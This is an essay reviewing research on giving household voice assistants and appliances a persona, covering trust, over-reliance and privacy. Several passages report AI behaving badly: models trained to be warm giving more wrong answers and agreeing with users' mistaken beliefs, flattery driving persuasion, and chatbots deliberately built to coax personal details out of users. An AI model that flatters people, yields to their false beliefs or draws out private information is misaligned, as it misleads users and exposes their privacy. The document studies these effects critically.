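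Amazon's optional styles for Alexa+ are the clearest example of an adjustable persona in products people own. The four styles, Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy, differ in expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. When GeekWire asked how things were going, Brief answered "All systems operational" and Sweet said it was "radiating pure joy!" Amazon blocks Sassy when its children's mode is on. Customers set the style separately on each device, so a kitchen speaker can use Brief while the one in the living room uses Sweet.

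Even in the Brief style, the assistant is still Alexa, with the same name and a choice of voices. The setting applies to the whole device, so everyone in the kitchen gets the style one person chose. Adjustments also have to work. When Del Rey asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly so that he could take notes, it kept changing its speed in the wrong direction, and he needed several minutes to fix it.

### Letting people set the personality themselves

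Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, studied what people do when they can adjust a character during a conversation. They built a text chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with eight five-step sliders for decency, engagement, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, neuroticism, serviceability (roughly, helpfulness) and subservience. The system added the current settings to the model's instructions with each user message.

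Sixty people used the chatbot for three tasks. In the "informational" task they talked through the stress of a deadline. In the "emotional" task they discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and in the "appraisal" task they worked out how to lead a difficult team. Each conversation lasted six exchanges. They set all eight sliders before it began and could move one slider after each exchange.

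The researchers then grouped similar settings. By the end of the deadline task, 47% of participants had a warm, lively and capable partner, while 38% had a calm assistant that scored low on most traits but high on serviceability. In the nightmare task, 58% ended with a thoughtful, supportive partner, and in the leadership task, 58% ended with a steady, polite helper. Participants emphasized serviceability most in every task and seldom changed engagement or decency much. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues would therefore guarantee those three qualities and let users adjust the rest. They suggest starting from a few ready-made personalities, because too many controls can tire people.

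Participants' average trust score also rose, from 3.57 before the study to 3.85 afterwards, a gain of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). But the first score measured trust in automated agents in general, while the second measured trust in a chatbot they had just used. The study also had no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, so the sliders may have had nothing to do with the gain. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

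No one also checked whether the chatbot deserved the extra trust. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues warn that humanlike qualities also foster misplaced trust. They want designers to make clear that users are talking to a bot and to hold back strong social cues in sensitive settings. They add that the sessions were short and that some people may have moved the sliders out of curiosity.

The experiment did not test kitchen appliances, and all three of its tasks, even the one labelled informational, invited people to talk about a difficulty of their own. More than a third still chose a calm assistant with little character in the deadline task, which suggests that many people might want even less character from a dishwasher.

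Letting users decide also leaves a question for the maker, who has to choose how the device behaves before anybody touches the settings. Many households may never change them. Someone who favors adjustment therefore still needs a view about the default, and the answer depends on the same disputed questions as the rest of the argument:

| Question | Leave personas out | Give devices a character | Decide device by device |
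|---|---|---|---|
| Does a persona distort trust? | Yes, it raises trust without making the device more reliable | A fitting character shows people what to expect | It depends on the task, and health needs more care than lighting |
| Does it cause overdisclosure? | People may tell a character more than the task needs | A good character includes care for privacy, as Amazon says of Alexa | It depends on the subject and on who is in the room |
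| Can a maker use it to steer people? | Yes, affection for a character can serve the seller | A character can help people do what they already want | Yes, so sensitive uses need safeguards |
| Does it do any good? | Little for an appliance, which can do its job without one | It makes a device easier to learn and more pleasant | A lot for some people and tasks, and nothing for others |
| Can a maker remove it? | Mostly, by dropping claimed feelings, opinions and small talk | No, because people hear a character in any voice | A maker can reduce it and give users the control |

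## Does a persona make people trust a device too much?

Critics of household personas predict that a character like Penny will make people trust a refrigerator more without making it more reliable. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on text chatbots. Making a chatbot more humanlike often doesn't change average trust. Some cues, such as a medical title, do raise trust, and in one experiment a warm manner led people to agree with wrong answers more often. Training a language model to sound kinder can also make its answers less accurate.

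### High trust and misplaced trust

Suppose a refrigerator gets timers right 99% of the time and food-safety questions right 85% of the time, and the household relies on it 97% of the time for both. That much trust is about right for timers but much too high for food safety. Out of every 100 food-safety answers, 15 are wrong, and a household that accepts 97% of the answers without knowing which are wrong will act on 14 or 15 of the wrong ones.

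If a persona raised reliance to 99%, the household would do slightly better on timers and slightly worse on food safety. So an increase in trust doesn't by itself show harm, and people may still rely on the device too much or too little even if an experiment finds that a persona doesn't change their trust.

Cutting reliance on food-safety answers to 85%, to match their accuracy, would help little if the household chose at random which answers to ignore. Out of every hundred answers, it would still act on about 13 wrong ones and would now ignore about 13 correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, in which people rely on advice appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

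People are better at telling good advice from bad when they find out whether the advice was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see it, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%, rates that were statistically indistinguishable.

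People find out every day whether a device's timer works, because they can see whether the eggs are done. They rarely find out whether its food safety advice was right. Someone who throws the chicken away never learns whether it was safe to eat, and someone who eats it and falls ill the next day may blame the restaurant where they had lunch. A household could use a refrigerator for years without learning that its food advice is less reliable than its timers.

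Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. They didn't vary the assistant's character, but a friendly character has more occasions to flatter people than a neutral one.

### A more humanlike chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, almost 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% put it on the "conscious" side of a scale.

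The same people answered quite differently when the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how quickly it replied. Flow and speed come from the conversational interface more than from a persona, so a refrigerator with no name and no claimed feelings might still seem humanlike to many people.

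When the researchers asked participants whether they would prefer an AI system that was more or less humanlike than the one they had just used, 76.2% chose "more" or "much more". This gives some support to designers who say that customers ask for character, although people may want something different from a chatbot than from a dishwasher.

The second experiment tested what humanlike design does to trust. It involved 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two groups of features:

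- **Design characteristics.** The humanlike version had a human emoji as its picture and a local first name (Alex in English). It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral way.
- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The plain version was factual and kept to the task.

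Each person got a chatbot with one of the four possible combinations of features. On a five-point scale, people rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.386 points more humanlike than the plainest one (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Each group of features alone produced about half of that increase. People didn't rate the humanlike versions as more intelligent or more competent.

The researchers measured trust with a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could return any amount. For example, someone who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. If it returned half, the participant finished with 120 points, and if it returned nothing, with 60. Sending more points therefore means expecting the chatbot to return a larger share.

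People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and the least humanlike chatbot. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, and further tests ruled out a difference that large. This is evidence that the effect on this kind of trust was very small or zero, rather than just a failure to detect one. People did send more messages to the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations, which matters to any company that profits from use.

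However, the game is a poor test of whether people would believe a device about leftover chicken. It measures whether they expect a chatbot to share its points, and the researchers had told them that it wanted to keep as many as possible. People could expect it to keep the points and still believe what it said about food. The survey was more relevant because one question asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly overall either.

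The result also may not apply directly to household devices for other reasons. Participants typed for a few minutes about everyday topics and didn't need the answers for anything. All four versions ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the plainest version was probably still fairly sociable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that a voice or a body might produce stronger reactions, and that people seeking medical or financial advice might respond differently.

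Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that Google had no role in the design or analysis, and they have published their data and code. They wrote their plan for the second experiment in advance but never formally registered it because an upload failed. None of this makes the trust result wrong, but Google benefits from that result, and it would be good to see someone else repeat the study.

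### Brazil and Japan

Results in some countries differed from the overall average. In Brazil, people said they trusted the chatbot more when its design was humanlike, and they were more inclined to use it again and to see it as a potential friend. In Japan, the version with the humanlike name, picture and writing style but without the added warmth had the opposite effect on all three measures.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users are more familiar with humanlike machines, expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic, but this is only a guess. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations but not a small one, and the researchers describe the comparisons as exploratory. In the abstract, they also overstate the rise in perceived humanness by describing it as reliable across all the countries.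 The combined humanlike design produced a significant rise only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

The first experiment gives clearer evidence that people in different countries differ in how humanlike they find a chatbot to begin with. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the same chatbot an average of 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

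If these differences are real, a maker can't test a persona in Ohio and assume it is harmless in São Paulo. Amazon already adapts Alexa's tastes to each country. The results from Brazil and Japan suggest that the amount of persona may need to change too, but they are too uncertain to show by how much.

### Names, voices and titles

Other experiments have changed single cues, or a few at a time, and some of them did find effects on trust.

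Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested eight versions of an investment-advice chatbot on 1,256 people, most of them in the United States. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and either a friendly or a machine-like writing style. The writing style had the clearest effect on how human the chatbot seemed. The photograph had a smaller effect, and the name had practically none, with average ratings of 3.86 for "David" and 3.85 for the code.

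None of the eight chatbot versions changed trust directly. But whichever version they had used, people who found the chatbot more humanlike also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill. Reani and colleagues conclude that humanlike design affects trust through the impression it makes on each person. That is possible, but the same pattern would also appear if trusting people were more inclined to see a chatbot as human. The designs also explained less than 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed, so even if that impression does raise trust, these designs would have had little effect on it.

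Speech had a more noticeable effect in an older experiment. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 Americans prepared answers to twenty questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". People who heard the voice rated the same information as more accurate.

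The word "I" did less. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but it made answers about careers seem less accurate. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, and neither had a general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. So the voice changed one judgment and left others alone. (Google's ethics board reviewed this study too.)

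The clearest effects come from the experiment whose setup was most like using a household device. Zhong and Ma (2022), in *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, had 106 people aged 61 to 84 in the Chinese city of Panzhihua talk to a small speaker about diet, exercise and colds. The participants believed the speaker was answering by itself, but an experimenter was playing recordings. Everyone met two characters, "Xiao Li", who had an ordinary occupation, and "Doctor Li", who had a medical one. A picture and an introduction card identified each character.

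Doctor Li and Xiao Li gave the same advice in the same voice, but on a five-point scale, people rated their trust in Doctor Li's ability at 4.25 and in Xiao Li's at 3.78. A sociable manner had a similar effect. Half of the participants heard plain answers such as "Fish and tofu can be eaten together", and the other half heard the same advice with small talk and encouragement added. Trust was 3.83 with the plain manner and 4.20 with the sociable one.

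Neither character was a doctor, so the title raised trust without improving the advice. One scripted answer, in keeping with traditional beliefs about food, warned people never to eat lamb with chestnuts, and the title gave that answer authority too. Zhong and Ma recommend giving health assistants a medical background because it makes older people trust them, though they also worry about excessive trust and the privacy problems it could bring. If the goal is for trust to match the quality of the advice, their result is a reason not to do this. However, participants met both characters, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

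A second experiment with older adults found much less. In *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed illustrated stories about a man named Arthur and his voice assistant, Robin, to 140 Americans with an average age of 66. Participants heard Robin remind Arthur about things like trash day or warn him of an emergency, and then explain why. Robin's voice was the same in every group, but its personality was agreeable, disagreeable, outgoing or reserved.

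Robin's personality changed how empathetic and likeable people found it, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it, how much they said they would rely on it, or how intelligent they thought it was. Each group had only 35 people, and trust tended to be lower for the disagreeable Robin, so a larger study might have found a significant difference. But that difference wouldn't necessarily mean that people trusted the polite Robin too much. The disagreeable Robin told Arthur that skipping trash day "would just repeat that mess", and people might reasonably trust a rude assistant less than a polite one.

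### When the device is wrong

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether a persona leads people to accept wrong answers in particular, which none of the experiments above did. The 199 participants were given six multiple-choice questions and shown a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three, and it was warm with some participants and neutral with the rest. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

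People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, as critics of personas predict. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, since some checked everything and others never checked. If the same is true at home, giving a device a plain tone won't persuade people who never check its answers to start.

The questions were obscure trivia, such as which man-eating animal had killed the most people, and participants earned ten pence for each one. They had little prior knowledge to check the chatbot's answer against, whereas people can usually tell by smell that chicken has gone bad. But Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted financial advisor more even though its guidance was worse, so the effect may not be limited to trivia.

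The table sets the six experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Setting | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, picture, writing style and warmth | Text, everyday chat | None overall; higher reported trust in Brazil, lower in Japan |
| Reani and colleagues | Name, photograph and writing style | Text, investment advice | None directly |
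| Cohn and colleagues | Voice and "I" | Text with or without speech, five subjects | Voice made answers seem more accurate; overall trustworthiness unchanged |
| Zhong and Ma | Medical title and sociable manner | Speaker, health advice | Both raised trust |
| Mathur and colleagues | Agreeableness and extraversion | Recorded voice, reminders and alerts | None significant |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth | Text, trivia | More agreement with wrong answers |

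The results differ partly because the studies measured trust in different ways: as points in a game, a rating of one answer, an opinion of the whole system, or agreement with a false statement. An overall rating could easily miss the effect that Yazan and colleagues found, because it averages in the occasions when the chatbot deserved trust.

The cues also conveyed different things. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think their humanlike chatbot failed to gain trust because it seemed no more competent. This would explain the results for Doctor Li, whose title directly suggests competence, and for Robin, whose personality didn't affect how intelligent it seemed. It doesn't explain why older people in Panzhihua trusted the sociable manner more, unless, as Zhong and Ma suggest, the small talk made the device seem to provide more information.

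Familiarity may also matter. None of the participants in Panzhihua had used a smart speaker before, while 84% of those who heard Robin had more than a little experience with voice assistants. Within the Panzhihua group, the sociable manner raised trust by 0.75 points among people who never used digital devices and by only 0.14 among those who used them daily. Only eleven people never used them, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses fade with familiarity. If that is right, a persona would distort trust most among people who have never owned a talking device.

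### A warm model can be a less accurate one

In all of these experiments, the researchers either controlled whether the answers were right or didn't examine their accuracy. A manufacturer can't assume that a persona doesn't affect accuracy, because the training or instructions that give a language model its character can also affect its answers.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, ranging from a small one that anyone can download to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 real chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained each model further on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version. The test questions had checkable answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

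The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, because warm models were more likely to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one replied that coughing was "an interesting response".

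People often ask about food this way, expressing both a hopeful belief and a low mood. Someone might say, "This chicken's still fine, isn't it? I've had an awful day and I can't face the store."

In the invented example, suppose warmth lowered the refrigerator's accuracy on food safety from 85% to 78%. A household that still relied on it 97% of the time would now act on about 21 wrong answers in every hundred answers it gave, instead of 14 or 15. The household's trust would be unchanged, so an experiment that measured only trust would not detect the problem.

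Further training can damage a model whatever the style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold and direct. These versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent. The models trained to be warm mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a manufacturer that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

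*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth is the cause. The researchers trained three models on a similar but larger collection of conversations without changing the tone, and accuracy fell about as much as it did with warm replies, or more. They attribute this to training on long, chatty conversations, which prepares models poorly for short factual questions.

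The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, since cold training did little damage in one and neutral training did a lot in the other. The number of training conversations and the size of the models may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were small, while the cold versions came from larger ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that small models may be damaged more by further training. This matters for appliances because a maker has a reason to choose a small, cheap model for a refrigerator.

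Despite their paper's title, Shi and colleagues found that warm training can still do some harm. When they also trained models on examples better matched to the tests, most of the damage disappeared. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models did worse after uniformly warm training, with scores falling from 0.50 to 0.27, from 0.31 to 0.22 and from 0.68 to 0.55. In every case, models that learned to vary their tone with the subject did better on this test than the uniformly warm ones.

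Their results for instructions alone may be more relevant to manufacturers, who can give a model a persona that way without retraining it. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, its trivia score was higher than with any other instruction they tried. The results were less predictable for a small Llama model from Meta. Warm instructions raised its mathematics score but cut its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

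*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similar variety when it compared agreeable and disagreeable personas on 13 downloadable models. Agreeableness made some models much more sycophantic, but had little effect on others or made them less so. A maker therefore can't use results from another model to judge whether its own persona is safe. It has to test the finished product with the persona switched on, using questions from worried and mistaken people as well as neutral ones. If Penny has a persona, the results for GPT-4o-mini suggest switching it off for questions about chicken.

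### Spoken answers at home

The best-supported finding relevant to talking devices is that people judge information to be more accurate when they hear it as well as read it. This applies even to a speaking refrigerator with no name and a flat tone, so removing the persona wouldn't remove the effect. A maker could reduce it by showing answers only on the screen when a mistake would be serious, and reading aloud only the answers to simple questions. That would disadvantage people with poor eyesight, who most need the spoken answers.

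The evidence against giving devices titles is also fairly direct, because Zhong and Ma's participants heard their advice from a speaker. A refrigerator that introduces itself as a nutritionist would probably gain trust it hadn't earned. There is little evidence that a first name does the same. The name "David" had no effect on its own in text, and none of these experiments tested a name alone in speech.

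Penny's small talk and expressions of concern fall somewhere in between. A sociable manner raised trust among older people who were new to smart speakers, while an agreeable one made no significant difference to trust among people who, for the most part, already knew voice assistants. Both experiments lasted a single session, and neither included wrong answers that participants could catch. The finding that warmth makes people accept more errors comes from research using text rather than speech.

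Mathur and colleagues also found that changing how Robin explained its reminders could raise trust without any change to its character. Some explanations referred to earlier conversations and others to sensors in the home, for example by saying that the kitchen bin was full. People trusted the sensor-based explanations more, especially in emergencies. The reserved Robin received the highest trust rating when it gave a sensor-based reason for a routine reminder.

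A refrigerator could do the same by saying, "This pack went in on Sunday." People can compare that date with the label on the pack, but they can't check whether Penny is worried. They may still trust the sentence too much, since the date might be wrong, and Samsung warns its customers to check the food list.

To find out whether Penny does harm, researchers would need to put the same talking refrigerator in many homes for several months, with a persona in half of them and a plain manner in the rest. They would include some errors on harmless subjects, such as how long an opened jar of mustard keeps its flavor, and count how often people noticed. They would also need to check beforehand that both versions were equally accurate. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the persona had changed how people behaved or how accurate the refrigerator was.

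## Do people tell a character more than they would tell a machine?

Researchers have two main explanations for why people confide in computers, with opposite implications for Penny. One is reciprocity. People tend to return confidences, so they should tell more to a refrigerator that talks about its own worries. The other is that people may open up to a machine because nobody is judging them, in which case they should tell a flat voice more than they tell Penny. There is some evidence for both. In recent experiments, though, asking people for personal information was the most reliable way to get it, and a device can ask without having a character.

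### Returning a confidence

When two people get to know each other, they usually begin with safe subjects and move on to personal ones as each matches what the other has revealed. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether consumers do something similar with computers. Reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange both affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information. A second experiment gave evidence that such an exchange can also affect how consumers behave in later interactions. Penny could use reciprocity by mentioning that it has been a long week before asking about the owner's, and sequence by starting with the shopping list and moving gradually to the divorce.

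Moon was one of Nass's co-authors on the computer personality experiments, and this paper is part of the same line of research, so Heyselaar's call for direct replication applies to it too. Later studies have also found that people reciprocate a chatbot's disclosures. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites one from 2020 in which users disclosed more when the chatbot disclosed things about itself, but adds that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's remarks are relevant and appropriate. This is difficult for a refrigerator, which can truthfully report that somebody left its door open for an hour but has nothing more intimate to disclose unless its maker invents it.

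### Nobody there to judge

People admitted more to computers than to interviewers long before computers could hold a conversation. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people revealed more when they answered questions on a computer than with traditional methods, especially about illegal or stigmatized behavior. The researchers suggested that the computer gave people "an illusion of privacy", as if their answers disappeared into it.

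*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked people about things like their sleep, nodded as they spoke and said it was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. In each group this was true for only some people, so the researchers could separate the effect of the belief from the effect of who was really in control.

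The researchers recruited 239 people and analyzed the results of 154, after excluding, among others, those who came away with the wrong idea of what was controlling the interviewer. People who believed a computer was in control scored 16.54 on a questionnaire about fear of judgment, compared with 18.61 for those who believed a hidden person was. The first group also scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression. Whether a computer or a person was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant complained about the listeners next door and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

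The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, which may differ from what they disclosed. The experiment also can't show that removing a persona increases disclosure, because both groups talked to the same sympathetic character. Gratch and colleagues thought the character would encourage disclosure by creating rapport without a human audience. But they also mention a finding by Vardoulakis that matters for an appliance people live with for years. People who dealt with a virtual human became more concerned with looking good over time, while people who used a text system became less so.

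A survey from Japan fits the idea that people confide in machines to avoid judgment better than it fits reciprocity. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Shibuya, 2026) analyzed 2,400 people's answers about their use of generative AI. Of the 152 who said they valued not having to worry what a non-human partner thinks, 45% had consulted AI about something they couldn't tell other people, compared with 10% of everyone else. This doesn't show that seeing AI as a machine made people confide in it, since someone with a secret has more reason to value a listener that won't judge. Freedom from judgment also explains only part of the behavior, because three-quarters of the people who had told AI a secret hadn't given that reason.

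Giving a device a face may make people less forthcoming. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a short overview of research on conversational interfaces, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an embodied character or a human interviewer. *From robots to chatbots*, a research review, describes another in which people disclosed less to a chatbot with a visual cue in its interface. If that holds at home, people might tell the refrigerator more about their drinking if its maker removed Penny's animated eyes.

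### What people actually disclosed

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, counted what people disclosed instead of asking how they felt about it. They had 502 people each talk to one text chatbot, and then used software to find the personal details in the conversations. The chatbots behaved in four ways:

- An ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
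- A direct chatbot openly asked for personal information.
- A helpful chatbot dealt with the user's request and then asked.
- A reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing. They told the reciprocal chatbot significantly more, but significantly less than they told the direct and helpful ones, even though all three asked for information at about the same rate. So asking made the biggest difference, and sympathy seems to have reduced how much people disclosed.

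However, the software counted false details along with true ones, and people were more likely to report lying to the direct and helpful chatbots. Zhan and colleagues checked participants' answers against the recruitment site's records, looked for obvious inventions, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details, 33 of them to the direct or helpful chatbot and only four to the reciprocal one. People also saw the reciprocal chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the other two that asked for personal details, and trusted it as much as the ordinary one. A sympathetic manner may therefore have produced fewer but more honest answers, from people who were less wary, which could well be worse for a household that doesn't want its details collected.

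Zhan and colleagues also tested a voluntary form that offered a more personalized chat in exchange for personal details. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that asked. The direct chatbot had no sympathetic character, so much of that gap must come from the conversation. With or without a name, a refrigerator that asks "Who is this meal for?" will probably collect more information than a settings page with the same question.

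An experiment with a talking machine that looked nothing like a person found no reciprocity. Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside an industrial robot arm that sorted pipes and made small talk. For half the participants, the arm's remarks included invented experiences and things that earlier users had supposedly told it, while for the other half it said little about itself. The researchers then rated how personal each of the participants' remarks was.

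People disclosed less to the version of the robot arm that "shared" more about itself. They disclosed more when the arm had just prompted them, and prompting narrowed the gap between the two versions. Pineda and colleagues suggest that personal remarks seemed out of place or insincere coming from an industrial arm. One participant ignored a question about favorite colors because the robot obviously didn't have one. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that the same self-disclosure could help or hurt an artificial speaker depending on how human it looked, and a refrigerator looks more like the arm than like a person. However, that experiment measured intimacy and trust, not what users revealed.

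Another possible reason is that the arm repeated what other people had told it. One participant expected it to "share what I say to like another worker later on" and stopped talking. Penny the refrigerator could have the same effect if she told a dinner guest about last month's prawns. But this would also accurately warn the guest that the refrigerator keeps records, whereas one without a persona might keep the same records and never mention them.

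Other humanlike cues have had smaller or less certain effects. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tested a robot that gave signs of attention while people spoke. It found no significant overall difference in how much information, thought or feeling they disclosed, though a further analysis found slight upward trends for information and feelings. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) found that a humanlike conversational style increased people's reported tendency to disclose information to a chatbot. The tendency was higher when the chatbot's appearance matched its style. This study measured intention to disclose, and Zhan and colleagues' results show why it also matters whether people's answers are true.

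In a very small experiment, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 people answer questions from two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant (Dolan, 2025, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). People wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that both were chatbots.

This seems to contradict Gratch and colleagues, whose participants felt more guarded when they believed a person was involved. The questions may explain the difference. Sam asked about neutral subjects such as work and personal goals, where people have little to be ashamed of, while the animated interviewer asked about psychological symptoms. Longer answers also aren't necessarily more private, and the answers people wrote to D12 expressed stronger emotions. The experiment combined a human name with a claim to be human, which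 household appliances don't make, so it can't show the effect of the name "Penny" by itself.

How much people disclose to a device may depend more on the role they give it than on its name. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT conversations, found some personal data in 22% of all turns. The figure was over 35% when people treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an advisor or an assistant. The role may not cause the disclosure, since people who want to discuss something private may be more likely to treat ChatGPT as a companion. But a maker who advertises a kitchen speaker as a friend is inviting the kind of conversation in which people reveal most.

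### From the microphone to the server

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) points out that researchers who study confiding in chatbots concentrate on the conversation and mostly ignore what happens to the information afterwards. A patient who tells a doctor something intimate relies on strict confidentiality, whereas a remark to a smart speaker can be shared much more widely.

Suppose a woman asks her Echo speaker to add chicken to the shopping list, "just one portion, because it's only me since the divorce." Behind her, her visiting sister says she's pregnant and hasn't told her employer.

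An Amazon Echo listens for its wake word, usually "Alexa", and starts sending audio to Amazon when it detects one, sometimes by mistake. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) cites an analysis of Alexa logs in which 26% of requests came straight after another, suggesting that the earlier one had failed. Of the rest, 9.6% were accidental or impossible to process. In 2018, an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as its wake word and then as instructions to send a message.

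Until March 28, 2025, some American customers could set three Echo models to turn speech into text on the device and send only the text to Amazon. Amazon ended this option, saying that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. The audio of the woman's request now goes to Amazon's servers, along with whatever the microphones picked up of her sister. Under the old setting, Amazon would still have received the text about the divorce, but not the audio.

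Customers can tell Amazon not to save recordings, and it then deletes the audio after processing each request. They can also have recordings deleted after three or 18 months, but they have to choose either option in the settings. Deleting the audio doesn't necessarily delete the transcript, as a US case over children's recordings showed.

In May 2023 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. They also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it sometimes kept the written transcripts. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change how it deletes data.

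In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings and transcribe them to improve the system. Amazon later let customers opt out. Apple and Google suspended similar reviews that summer and then made them opt-in. Gratch and colleagues' participants felt more afraid of judgment when they believed a person was listening. Before the Bloomberg report, Alexa customers had much less reason to think a person would hear them, although a reviewer might listen to the recording days later.

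Companies can use recordings to train their software to understand speech. The Federal Trade Commission said that children's recordings were especially valuable to Amazon for this training because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'. The settlement barred Amazon from creating or improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

What people tell Alexa may reach other companies, which write many of its functions, known as skills. Someone ordering groceries through Alexa, for example, may be using one of these skills. Seymour and Such cite research that found problems with how platforms vet skills and how skills handle data. They also describe a legal debate over police access to recordings that companies store in the cloud.

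Customers have also sued Amazon. In July 2025 a federal judge in Seattle allowed Alexa users nationwide to sue as a group over claims that Amazon had recorded and kept their conversations without properly telling them.

### What users believe about their recordings

Seymour and Such review earlier research which found that users were unsure when their devices were recording and what companies did with the audio after carrying out a request. Some users saw hackers as a greater threat to their privacy than the company's own data collection. What users did know was usually limited to their own brand of assistant.

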